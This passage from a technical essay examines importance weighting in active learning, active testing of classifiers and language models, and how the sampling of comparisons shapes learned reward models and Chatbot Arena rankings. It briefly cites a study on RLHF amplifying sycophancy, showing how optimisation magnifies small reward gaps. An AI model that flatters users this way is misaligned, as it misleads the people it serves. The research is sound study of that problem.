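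This shows that a method with weights can work well for deep networks, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. The methods also chose different examples. The other active methods usually took the ones with the highest scores, while the weighted method selected at random with unequal probabilities. Random selection can itself help. Murray and colleagues cite an analysis by Kirsch and colleagues in which randomised selection was never worse than picking the top scores. Measuring the effect of the weights would require training an unweighted network on the examples that the weighted method selected.

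The weights were also far from a full correction. The maximum was 2 on five of the six smaller datasets and 1.5 on the other. With a maximum of 2, an image with a selection probability of 0.05 had a tenth of the weight it would have in an unbiased loss. On these datasets all the weights lay between 1 and 2, so the effective sample size stayed above 88 per cent of the number of labels. The weights could vary much more on Open Images, where the maximum was 10. The good results therefore support mild weights on the smaller datasets and are compatible with the view that full weights add too much variance.

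Even flexible models can need weights, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to whether to use them. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* describes a 2023 result by Gogolashvili and colleagues that weighting can be necessary even for non-parametric models, whose complexity can grow with the data, if they are misspecified. A penalty or a short training run can also force a large network to compromise between examples, so weights can matter there too.

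### An experiment to separate the explanations

The three explanations lead to different predictions. If overfitting cancels the bias, weights should become more useful as other methods reduce overfitting. If variance is the problem, weighted networks should vary more than unweighted ones from one labelled set to another, and limiting the largest weights should help. If weights lose their influence once a network has fitted its labels, any difference between weighted and unweighted networks should shrink as training continues.

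One experiment could test all of these. It would start with many labelled sets, each chosen actively with recorded selection probabilities, and train three networks on each set: one without weights, one with the LURE weights, and one with the same LURE weights shuffled at random among the examples. Shuffling keeps the weights just as uneven but removes their connection with how the examples were selected, so they no longer correct the bias.

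| Explanation | LURE weights compared with no weights | Shuffled weights compared with no weights |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting cancels the bias | Worse | About the same |
| Weights add variance | No better, or worse | Worse |
| Weights lose their influence | Different early, similar late | Different early, similar late |

The comparison is imperfect because shuffling can give large weights to hard examples and so add more variance than the real weights would. Repeating the experiment with randomly selected training sets, which have no bias to correct, would show how much harm uneven weights do by themselves.

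The researchers would also have to vary the training length and the strength of the penalty on large parameters, and choose the best settings separately for each kind of weighting. If active learning bias helps only by restraining overfitting, a well-chosen penalty should help just as much, and the unweighted networks should lose their advantage. Replacing the logistic loss with one whose tail decays more slowly would show whether weights help when they keep influencing the trained network.

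Such an experiment would need many more runs than the 45 that Farquhar and colleagues used. If weighting changes the test loss by a tenth of the standard deviation of the difference between paired networks, the experiment would need about 400 labelled sets for the average difference to reach two standard errors.

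## Is the correction useful for evaluating a finished model?

Weighting is more straightforward in evaluation than in training. There is no overfitting bias if the finished model never trained on the test labels. The tester wants to know the average loss itself, so an unbiased estimate is directly useful. High-loss points can also continue to have small weights, which keeps LURE's variance low. Kossen and colleagues use the term "active testing" for deliberately choosing which test points to label.

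### Selecting by the model's own confidence

*Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) describes several situations in which a user needs new test labels. A supplier may keep its training data confidential, or spammers may have changed their messages since a filter was trained. The model may also come from an active learner, so examples held out from the data it chose to have labelled are a biased sample.

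Their method draws items from a pool with replacement and divides the weighted loss by the sum of the weights. For the 0–1 loss, it sets the selection probability of an item in proportion to

$$\sqrt{(1-2R_\theta)(1-c)+R_\theta^2},$$

where c is the model's confidence in its prediction and R_θ is the error rate that the model's own probabilities imply. If R_θ is 0.05, an item with a confidence of 0.5 is about 13 times as likely to be picked as one with a confidence of 1. The second item still has a positive probability because of the division by the total weight. After that division, an item's contribution to the variance depends on how far its loss is from the average loss, and a loss of zero is also some distance from the average.

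In one test, the researchers trained a spam filter on emails received up to February 2008 and evaluated it on later ones. Seventy chosen labels gave about the same accuracy as 200 random ones. They also asked how best to spend 220 labels on training and testing together. One learner used all 220 as a random sample and estimated its error by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the labels and tests on the rest. An active learner trained on 120 labels, 20 of them random, and kept 100 for testing:

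| Data | Error rate, random training | Error rate, active training | Estimate off by: cross-validation | Estimate off by: 100 random labels | Estimate off by: 100 chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 10.3% | 4.9% | 2.45 points | 1.72 points | 1.37 points |
| Digits 4 and 9 (MNIST) | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.12 points | 0.63 points | 0.46 points |
| Digits 4 and 9 (USPS) | 3.6% | 2.7% | 1.18 points | 1.23 points | 0.84 points |

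Choosing the test labels actively made the average error of the estimate 20 to 32 per cent smaller than testing on random labels.

The method did worse than random testing for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that was wrong on several test items with extreme confidence. The selection rule rarely picked those items. Overconfidence also lowers R_θ, and only R_θ keeps the selection probability of a confident prediction above zero.

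### Predicting the errors with a second model

A model's own probabilities are a poor guide to its confident mistakes. Kossen and colleagues therefore train a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the labels in the test pool. They pick items in proportion to the loss that the tested model f would have if the surrogate's probabilities π were right. For the logistic loss, this is

$$-\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log f_y(x).$$

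Suppose f gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99, while the surrogate gives the same answer 0.6. The expected loss of f is 0.056 under its own probabilities and 1.85 under the surrogate's. Using the surrogate's probabilities therefore makes the item 33 times as likely to be picked, relative to items on which the two models agree.

The tester can retrain the surrogate as labels arrive. The estimate comes from LURE, so a bad surrogate makes it more variable but does not bias it. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum selection probability.

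The true expected loss is the best possible basis for selecting inputs only if each input's loss is certain. With noisy labels, the square-root rule of Imberg and colleagues gives an estimate with lower variance.

Their experiments suggest that a surrogate should make different mistakes from the tested model. When they trained an image network on only 250 FashionMNIST pictures, using the network's own uncertainty to choose which test images to label worked worse than choosing at random. The best surrogate was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that took less computation to train than the network. For networks trained on full-sized training sets, they used groups of similar networks as surrogates. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has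 a hundred classes.

Acquisition functions designed for training do not work as well for evaluation. BALD gives low scores to inputs whose labels are merely noisy, but those inputs still add to a model's loss. In a test on FashionMNIST, BALD gave worse estimates than predictive entropy.

### Replacing the losses with predictions

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, use the surrogate for the estimate itself. Their active surrogate estimator averages the predicted loss over the whole pool:

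$$\hat R_{\text{ASE}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_n)}\big[\ell(y,f(x_n))\big].$$

Labels affect the result only by improving the surrogate. The estimator has no weights, so the tester can always pick the top-scoring item. A new score designed for this purpose resembles BALD but gives more influence to the possible labels on which f would have a high loss.

One experiment compared a surrogate estimator with LURE, the importance-weighted estimator, and with random testing. The model being evaluated was a network trained on 2,000 handwritten digits that included no sevens, while the test pool of 60,000 images contained them. The surrogates used by the first two methods were regularly retrained. Over 100 runs, the surrogate estimator had a lower squared error than LURE or random testing. LURE's error sometimes jumped when an ambiguous or mislabelled image was selected,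 because the surrogate had predicted a low loss for that image, which gave it a large weight.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested networks trained on 40,000 images and did not update the surrogates during testing. The surrogate estimator therefore used no test labels, yet it was more accurate than LURE with up to 50 test labels. This worked because the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. When the researchers stopped updating the surrogates in the experiment with the missing sevens, both methods performed poorly.

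The surrogate estimator thus lacks LURE's protection against a bad surrogate. In the earlier stream of 1,000 messages, a spam filter was wrong on 30 of 100 doubtful messages and 18 of the other 900, an error rate of 4.8 per cent. If a surrogate correctly predicted the 30 mistakes in the doubtful group but only 9 among the other 900, its estimate would be 3.9 per cent, and further labels would change that estimate only if they changed the surrogate.

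### Correcting the predictions

Labels can instead correct the predictions directly. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed this approach for estimating population quantities such as the approval rating of a politician. Let g_n be a predicted value for item n, y_n its true value, p_n its selection probability, and Q_n equal 1 if it receives a label and 0 otherwise. For an average, their estimator is

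$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(g_n+\frac{Q_n}{p_n}\,(y_n-g_n)\Big).$$

The prediction covers every item, and the weighted term removes its error on average. A model's risk is also a population average, of losses instead of y values, so the same formula applies to evaluation. In the spam example, the correction adds back the 9 missing mistakes on average and brings the estimate to 4.8 per cent.

The remaining variance depends on (y_n − g_n)², so good predictions reduce it. In the spam example, the predictions reduce it by less than 2 per cent, because they give all 900 confident messages the same 1 per cent chance of error and so do not identify the 18 that the filter gets wrong.

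Predictions are more useful when they distinguish between individual items. Zrnic and Candès estimated Americans' approval of Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election, using survey respondents' backgrounds to predict their answers. For every 1,000 answers that a plain random sample needed, a random sample combined with these predictions needed roughly 200, and active selection with the same predictions needed fewer than 150. Active selection contributed more in an analysis of age and income in census data, where it reduced the number from about 500 to about 200.

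The square-root rule applies here too, with prediction errors in place of losses, so the method is vulnerable to overconfident predictions. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their selection rule with uniform sampling. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) showed in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that active selection can still be worse than random selection when the uncertainty scores are poor. They raise the selection probabilities to a power between 0 and 1 and rescale them to fit the budget. This causes no bias, unlike flattening the weights. They choose the power that gives the lowest estimated variance, allowing for errors in the uncertainty scores.

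In three tests on texts, selection was based on the confidence that the language model GPT-4o reported in its own annotations. Ordinary active selection often gave wide confidence intervals, but the flattened version was essentially never worse than random or ordinary active selection. The formal guarantee that it is never worse requires large samples and good estimates of the prediction errors. Li and colleagues also warn that the result is sensitive to how much error the user allows for.

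Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn the whole curve that turns uncertainty into selection probability, choosing it to minimise the variance of the estimate of interest. They used chest X-rays to compare how common enlarged hearts were among patients above and below 40, and their estimates were about as precise as those from nearly three times as many random labels without predictions. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes another variant by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which optimises the rate at which true labels supplement a model's predictions instead of fixing the number of labels in advance.

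### Testing language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label would take a great deal of computation for a large language model. Berrada and colleagues built theirs once, by in-context learning, which means putting labelled examples in the model's prompt without changing its parameters. Most surrogates had 50 examples, and those for the hardest task had 5. They tested the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, each with and without examples in the prompt. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, identify subjective sentences and hate speech, and answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark.

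Across the four tasks other than MMLU, with Llama surrogates and budgets of up to 400 labels, LURE's squared error was 32 per cent lower than that of random testing at the median. Since squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, LURE needs about a third fewer labels to reach the same error. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for the model ten times its size. The active surrogate estimator usually did much worse than LURE because the fixed surrogate's errors directly biased its estimate.

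The savings were less dependable on MMLU. When the tested model was the larger Llama with examples in its prompt, LURE with a surrogate of the same size had a squared error about 40 per cent higher than random testing at 400 labels. Berrada and colleagues call the failures on this task graceful, which is fair in that the error kept falling as labels accumulated.

LURE failed worst on SST-2, the film-review dataset, when the larger Llama served as its own surrogate. Both roles used the same examples in the prompt, so the surrogate's predictions always matched the tested model's. With 400 labels, LURE's squared error was more than three times that of random testing. The researchers examined the 136 sentences, out of a pool of 10,000, on which the model's loss exceeded 3. About two-thirds had wrong labels, and removing all 136 solved the problem.

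A few such sentences can cause so much error because their losses and weights are large. These 136 sentences account for at least 27 per cent of the pool's total loss. Berrada and colleagues keep every selection probability at or above a tenth of the uniform rate, so a sentence at that minimum has a weight of about 10. If all 136 were at the minimum, about 58 per cent of runs with 400 labels would select none of them, and the estimate would usually be far too low. In other runs, a single sentence with a loss of 5 would add 0.125 to the estimate, when the true average loss is only 0.18.

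Wrong labels were only part of the problem. About 45 of the removed sentences were not mislabelled, so the model had probably made confident mistakes on many of them. An evaluation should find such mistakes, but they would affect LURE in the same way as wrong labels. Using the smaller Llama as the surrogate avoided the failure without removing any sentences.

A tester normally has only one run, so they cannot see how the estimate would vary between runs. Berrada and colleagues resample the weighted losses from that run to estimate LURE's mean squared error. Their approximate 95 per cent intervals contained the true mean squared error 88 per cent of the time, and about 94 per cent of the time in most runs once there were at least 100 labels. These intervals are for the size of the estimate's error and are not confidence intervals for the model's risk. Resampling also cannot reveal a group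 of high-loss items that were never sampled.

### Stratified testing of written answers

Those classification tests used the probability of a single word as the model's answer. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning and answers. They tried LURE with two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty, and with 100 labels, neither version beat random testing on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to large weights on questions that were easy for the surrogate but not for the tested model.

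Their alternative divides the pool into groups, or strata, and samples at random within each. A smaller model answers every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers have the same meaning form one stratum, and the rest go into four equal strata according to how much the answers vary. Neyman allocation, a classic rule from survey sampling, assigns labels to stratum h in proportion to N_h σ_h, where N_h is its size and σ_h is the standard deviation of the tested model's loss within it. Since σ_h is unknown, Liu and colleagues replace it with

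$$\sqrt{s_h(1-s_h)}+0.75,$$

where s_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. Averaging the strata's mean losses in proportion to their sizes gives an unbiased estimate.

With 70 labels, the method's mean squared error was up to 28 per cent lower than random testing's. For the same precision, it needed 15 to 28 per cent fewer labels across the four benchmarks, an average of 22.9 per cent. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels to match 30 random ones.

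The method still uses importance weights, but they vary little. The square root is at most 0.5, so no stratum's sampling rate can be more than 1.67 times another's, apart from rounding. LURE might have done better with equally mild selection probabilities, so the comparison does not show that stratification itself caused the difference in performance. The benchmarks had answers that a program could check, and the method remains untested on open-ended writing.

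### Measuring a reward model's accuracy

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it scores the annotator's preferred response higher. None of these experiments measured this accuracy, but the same estimators apply because it equals one minus the average 0–1 loss. The surrogate could be a different reward model, used to predict how likely annotators are to disagree with the one being tested.

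Suppose a pool holds 10,000 ordinary comparisons. In 2,000 of them, the reward model's scores are close and it is right 60 per cent of the time. In the other 8,000, the scores are far apart and it is right 90 per cent of the time. Its true accuracy is 84 per cent. An active learner that favours close pairs collects 400 labels from them and 100 from the clear ones, picking at random within each group, and the developers keep all 500 out of training. On average, the reward model gets 240 of the close pairs and 90 of the clear ones right, for a naive accuracy of 66 per cent.

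The correct weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for close pairs and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for clear ones. The weighted accuracy is then (0.25 × 240 + 4 × 90)/500 = 84 per cent. But the 100 clear pairs now determine most of the estimate, so its precision is poor:

| Test labels | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 400 close and 100 clear, unweighted | 66% | 2.0 points |
| 400 close and 100 clear, weighted | 84% | 2.4 points |
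| 500 random | 84% | 1.6 points |
| 145 close and 355 clear, weighted | 84% | 1.5 points |
| 400 close and 300 clear, weighted | 84% | 1.5 points |

A random test set of about 224 comparisons would be as precise as the 500 weighted ones. Even the best split, with 29 per cent of the 500 labels on close pairs, would need only about 15 per cent fewer labels than an equally precise random test set. Close pairs that help to train a reward model are therefore an inefficient way to test it.

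If the developers already have the 500 held-out labels, though, they can weight them without any new labeling. Adding 200 labels for randomly chosen clear pairs would make the estimate slightly more precise than one from a new random test set of 500. Weighting requires a recorded selection probability above zero for every pair, while a random test set needs no such records and works equally well for any reward model.

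Naive accuracy can also rank reward models wrongly. Suppose a second reward model is right on 72 per cent of the first model's close pairs and 87 per cent of its clear ones. Both models are 84 per cent accurate overall, but the second scores 75 per cent on the 500 chosen labels, 9 points above the first. The gap arises only because the labels were chosen according to the first model's near-ties.

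A reward model that is 60 per cent accurate on near-ties may be as accurate as possible. If the Bradley–Terry model is exact and the true rewards differ by 0.4, annotators choose the better response only 60 per cent of the time, so even a perfect reward model could not match their choices more often. Weighting restores the pool's mix of close and clear comparisons, but it does not remove annotators' disagreement on the close ones.

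## Does the choice of comparisons change the reward that is learned?

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and a reward model is flexible enough to express the true rewards, the choice of comparisons affects only how precisely it learns them. If either condition fails, different mixes of comparisons can produce different learned rewards, even with unlimited labels. The choice of response pairs then matters for the same reason that the choice of inputs matters when fitting a straight line to a curve.

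### When the mix affects only precision

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analysed training on unlimited comparisons, with pairs drawn from any distribution. Apart from constants, they showed that the expected Bradley–Terry loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{a,b\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(a\succ b\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b))\big)\Big],$$

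where KL measures the mismatch between the true chance that a beats b and the fitted one. The average counts each pair as often as it appears in the data. As with any correct model, a reward that makes every mismatch zero minimises the loss under every mix.

This guarantee covers only pairs that appear in the data. If the responses fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, adding any constant to all the scores in one group doesn't change the loss. Pukdee and colleagues also found that the number of labels needed depends on how far apart the rewards are and how well the comparisons connect the responses.

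A reward model can be too simple to fit the true rewards even when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose the true rewards are 0 for a one-word answer, 2 for a paragraph and 1 for an essay, and the reward model scores each answer as a constant η times its length, coded as 0, 1 or 2 respectively. Annotators prefer the paragraph to the single word 88 per cent of the time, which pushes η up, but prefer the essay to the paragraph only 27 per cent of the time, which pushes η down. Suppose also that the data contain only these two kinds of comparison. If more than 62 per cent of them pair a paragraph with an essay, η becomes negative and the one-word answer gets the highest score.

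Real reward models are far more flexible, but they still use the same parameters to score every response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about rewards that are linear in fixed features. Such a reward can rank two responses in the wrong order even if every annotator agrees on the right order, because its parameters also have to fit all the other comparisons.

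### Three responses and two winners

The Bradley–Terry model can also fail because annotators disagree with one another. Suppose they rank three responses to the same prompt as follows:

| Share of annotators | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 54% | A, B, C |
| 6% | A, C, B |
| 36% | B, C, A |
| 4% | C, B, A |

A randomly chosen annotator prefers A to B with probability 0.6, A to C with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, no set of rewards can produce these three probabilities, because odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 13.5 to 1 for A over C, which is a probability of 0.93 rather than 0.6.

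Training therefore has to compromise, and the compromise depends on which pairs the annotators see:

| | True value | All three pairs equally often | Only A–B and A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A beats B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Chance that A beats C | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Chance that B beats C | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Rewards of A, B and C | none fit | 1.03, 1.17, 0 | 0.41, 0, 0 |

When all pairs are sampled equally, B has the highest reward. If each pair is compared once, B wins an average of 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 comparisons and A wins 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. An active learner that selects pairs with uncertain outcomes would choose A–B and A–C and skip B–C, where 90 per cent of annotators prefer B. It would then rank A first and give B and C the same reward. A stays first as long as B–C makes up less than 20 per cent of the comparisons and the rest are split evenly between A–B and A–C.

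Importance weights can restore the result of equal sampling if the learner sometimes picks B–C. Suppose 2 per cent of its labels are for B–C and 49 per cent are for each of the other pairs. Weights of 16.7 for B–C and 0.68 for the others give each pair a third of the total weight, and with enough labels B comes first again. With only 1,000 labels, the weighted fit would put B first in about 88 per cent of runs, compared with about 95 per cent for unweighted equal sampling.

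If the learner never picks the pair B–C, no weights can correct for the omission, because the labels for A–B and A–C are compatible with any preference between B and C. That preference affects the ranking, since under equal sampling of the pairs B comes first only if more than 80 per cent of annotators prefer it to C.

Optimisation can magnify the small gap of about 0.15 between the rewards of A and B. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard idealised result in which training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of optimisation. If A and B start out equally likely, B becomes 1.16 times as likely as A when β is 1, and about 18 times as likely when β is 20.

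### Why the fitted reward depends on the mix

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that this dependence is general. They assume that both responses in a comparison come independently from the same distribution π, and that each response can have any reward. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best-fitting reward r^π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[\sigma(r^{\pi}(y)-r^{\pi}(z))\big]$$

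for every response y that π can produce. The fit therefore gets each response's average win rate right, but it can be wrong about individual pairs. In the equal-sampling column above, A's chance of beating B is 0.14 too low and its chance of beating C is 0.14 too high, so the errors cancel.

The theorem follows from this cancellation. Suppose the fit is wrong about y against some response y′. If y′ becomes more common and every other response becomes half as common, the error on that pair counts for more in y's average, and the errors no longer cancel. The old reward now gives y the wrong average win rate, so it cannot be the best fit for the new distribution. Whenever no Bradley–Terry reward matches the true preferences, then, the best-fitting reward depends on the sampling distribution. (The theorem states that the reward difference between y and y′ itself must change. The proof shows only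 that the difference between y and at least one response changes, which is enough to make the two reward models different.)

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a related result for reward models that pool annotators with different preferences. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the others. Halpern and colleagues state the result for any distribution of candidate responses. The right-hand side of the equation above rises with the reward of y, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward.

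The choice of responses in the pool can determine which one wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three of them rank blue first, red second and green last. The other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Between red and blue alone, blue wins by three votes to two. With green included, red has 7 pairwise wins and blue has 6, although nobody ranks green first and nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

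The Borda result requires every response to face the same mix of opponents. Active selection usually prevents this, so a response's raw win rate is a poor guide to its fitted reward. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the Bradley–Terry model is exact, and the learner compares only neighbours. Each of the two middle responses wins half its comparisons, but training still gives them different rewards because the fitted rewards also depend on which opponents each one faced.

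If preferences are regular enough, changing the response distribution does not change the ranking. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied identity preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They proved that the order of the responses stays the same under strong transitivity, which requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as either of the other two. The Borda result implies the same for fitted rewards when both responses come from one distribution. The A, B, C example violates the condition, since A beats C with probability only 0.6 while B beats C with probability 0.9. They also showed that without strong transitivity, there are preferences with a clear best response that sampling can move to any position except last.

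Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on different parts of a real dataset. Annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was more harmless. The researchers then tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Training comparisons | Harmful answer gets the higher score | Accuracy on helpfulness |
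|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The annotators' instructions differed between the two halves, so the results do not isolate the effect of choosing different pairs. They do show that the composition of a pooled dataset can greatly affect the learned reward. An active learner that was more uncertain about one half, and took most of its labels from it, would probably shift the reward towards that half's criterion.

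### Evidence against the Bradley–Terry model

The largest test so far uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models to test whether a given difference in score has the same effect on the odds of winning for every pair of models, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

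They found that votes between related models were more decisive than the scores implied. The log odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other opponents implied 60.3 per cent. A smaller set of votes on newer models showed the same pattern, though less clearly. The estimate for versions of the same model falls to 1.21 when the analysis includes all ties.

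A plausible explanation is that people compare similar answers on the few details that differ, so even a small advantage is easy to see. If this also holds for individual answers, pairs from one language model would suggest larger reward differences than pairs from different models. Bakshi and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis, because Arena scores a model across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt.

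Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, used a smaller set of Arena votes to test whether any scores could explain the results. If they could, the log odds of winning would add up to zero around every loop of models, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. Across 32 models and 15,001 decisive votes, no scores could account for 4.2 per cent of the variation in log odds, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the evidence (p = 0.06).

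Xing's explanation is limited attention. Some differences in quality are easy to notice and others take effort to find, so an even split of votes can mean that two responses are equally good or that annotators missed an important difference. In Xing's model, the log odds for a pair equal the true difference in reward multiplied by the attention that the pair receives, plus any default tendency to choose one side. When preferences are fairly close to even, the fitted reward approximately minimises

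$$\sum_{\text{pairs}}\rho_{ab}\,\big(\ell_{ab}-(r_a-r_b)\big)^2,$$

where ℓ_ab is the observed log odds and ρ_ab is the share of comparisons that pair a with b. The sampling policy therefore enters the fit directly, as the weight on each pair's error.

Xing gives an example with the same pattern as the earlier one. The true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and a majority makes the right choice in every pair. But annotators notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences, so the log odds for B–C are five times as large. With equal sampling, the fitted reward wrongly ranks B above A. Comparison labels alone cannot show whether a strong preference reflects a large difference in quality or one that is easy to see. Xing adds that active selection cannot make up for low attention if it leaves the annotators' attention unchanged.

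Both studies found that a single score per model does not fit the votes, but their explanations differ. Limited attention should make votes between hard-to-distinguish models less decisive, whereas Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between near-copies were more decisive. Both studies also found that the practical effect in Arena was small. The leaderboard order barely changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for related models, and the best scores in Xing's data lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. How much the same failures distort reward models is unknown.

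### Which distribution should the reward suit?

A loss estimate is unbiased only for a particular target distribution, and weights based on selection probabilities make that target the pool. The pool is a reasonable target if it resembles the prompts and responses for which the reward model will be used, but it often reflects what was easy to collect. For example, if Melikidze and colleagues had used a different set of 30 language models, each response would have been compared with different responses.

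Even adding paraphrases to the pool can change the result. If the pool in the A, B, C example contains two extra copies of A and annotators are indifferent between copies, each copy of A wins an average of 2.2 of its comparisons with the other four responses, while B wins 2.1. A now ranks first under equal sampling. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. This makes the reward less sensitive to near-duplicates, but it requires a choice of similarity measure.

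The natural target for prompts is what users will ask. Real reward models share parameters across prompts, so common prompts influence the scores on rare ones. If every prompt and response had a separate, unrestricted score, the learned reward would not depend on how common each prompt is, because the fit for one prompt would not affect the others. Even when the prompts match what users ask, researchers must still decide which responses to compare and whose preferences to count. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a low score, although it matters greatly to a minority.

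The case for fitting the reward model to outputs of the language model being trained is that the reward model will have to score those outputs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model that cannot express people's true reward exactly. Developers fit it to responses the language model produced before reinforcement learning. As training changes the language model, the best approximation for the old responses is generally no longer the best for the new ones, and more labels on the old responses do not fix this. Ackermann and colleagues therefore aim for a reward model that suits the current outputs at each stage of training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses the same target for the same reason.

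This target changes during training, partly because the reward changes what the language model produces. In the A, B, C example, if both responses in each comparison come from the language model, B has a higher reward than A only while C makes up more than a quarter of the outputs. A language model that starts by producing all three equally often would first learn to favour B and avoid C. Once C falls below a quarter, a reward refitted to the new outputs ranks A first. If C disappears, new comparisons contain no information about its score.

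Chen and colleagues studied such feedback loops for identity preference optimisation. In each round, the current language model supplies some of the responses for comparison, and training keeps the next version close to a reference model. If preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the language model can keep oscillating. If preferences satisfy a strict form of strong transitivity, its outputs can narrow to the single most preferred response. Both problems become more likely with stronger updates, a larger share of the current model's own responses, and a reference model that follows the current one closely. Simulations with preferences constructed from human ratings showed both problems. Mixing in responses from a fixed source can prevent the oscillations if the updates are mild enough, but developers then have to choose the source and how many of its responses to use.

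For a single prompt with possible answers A, B and C, no mix of comparisons is inherently the right one. Sixty per cent of annotators rank A first and 40 per cent rank it last, while 36 per cent rank B first and 6 per cent rank it last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower but stronger support, and note the criticism that it can favour bland ones. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that an option that most people rank first should win. More labels would make the estimates of these percentages more precise, but would not settle which response should have the higher reward.

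Munos and colleagues avoid the dependence on the mix by not giving each response a single score. Their preference model takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer, so it can learn all three probabilities in the example if it is flexible enough and has enough labels for every pair. They then train a language model to produce responses that no alternative beats on average, which here means always choosing A. The preference model still needs some B–C labels to predict that pair correctly, and the training objective favours the majority when annotators disagree.

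## Should reward models trained on chosen comparisons be weighted?

Importance weights are already used with preference data to rank language models on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard fits a Bradley–Terry model with one score per language model, so it cannot match every pair's win rate, and the scores depend on which pairs voters see. A reward model minimises the same loss but is far more flexible, and there is much less evidence that weights improve it.

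### How Chatbot Arena chose and weighted votes

Users of Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, but the site picks the two language models that answer. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a rule that picks each pair a with probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}},$$

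where n_a is the number of votes the pair already has and Σ̂_a is an estimate of the variance behind its win rate. The difference is proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for that win rate.

To compute the scores, they divide each vote's loss by the probability P of picking that pair:

$$\hat\xi=\arg\min_{\xi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{P(A_t)}\,\ell_t(\xi),$$

where A_t is the pair shown at step t and ℓ_t is the logistic loss on its vote. This is the correction for streams, with pairs of models in place of inputs. The weighted scores are those that would fit best if all pairs were equally common, whatever mix the site actually showed. Chiang and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals that remain valid in large samples when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

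### Rankings from adaptively chosen votes

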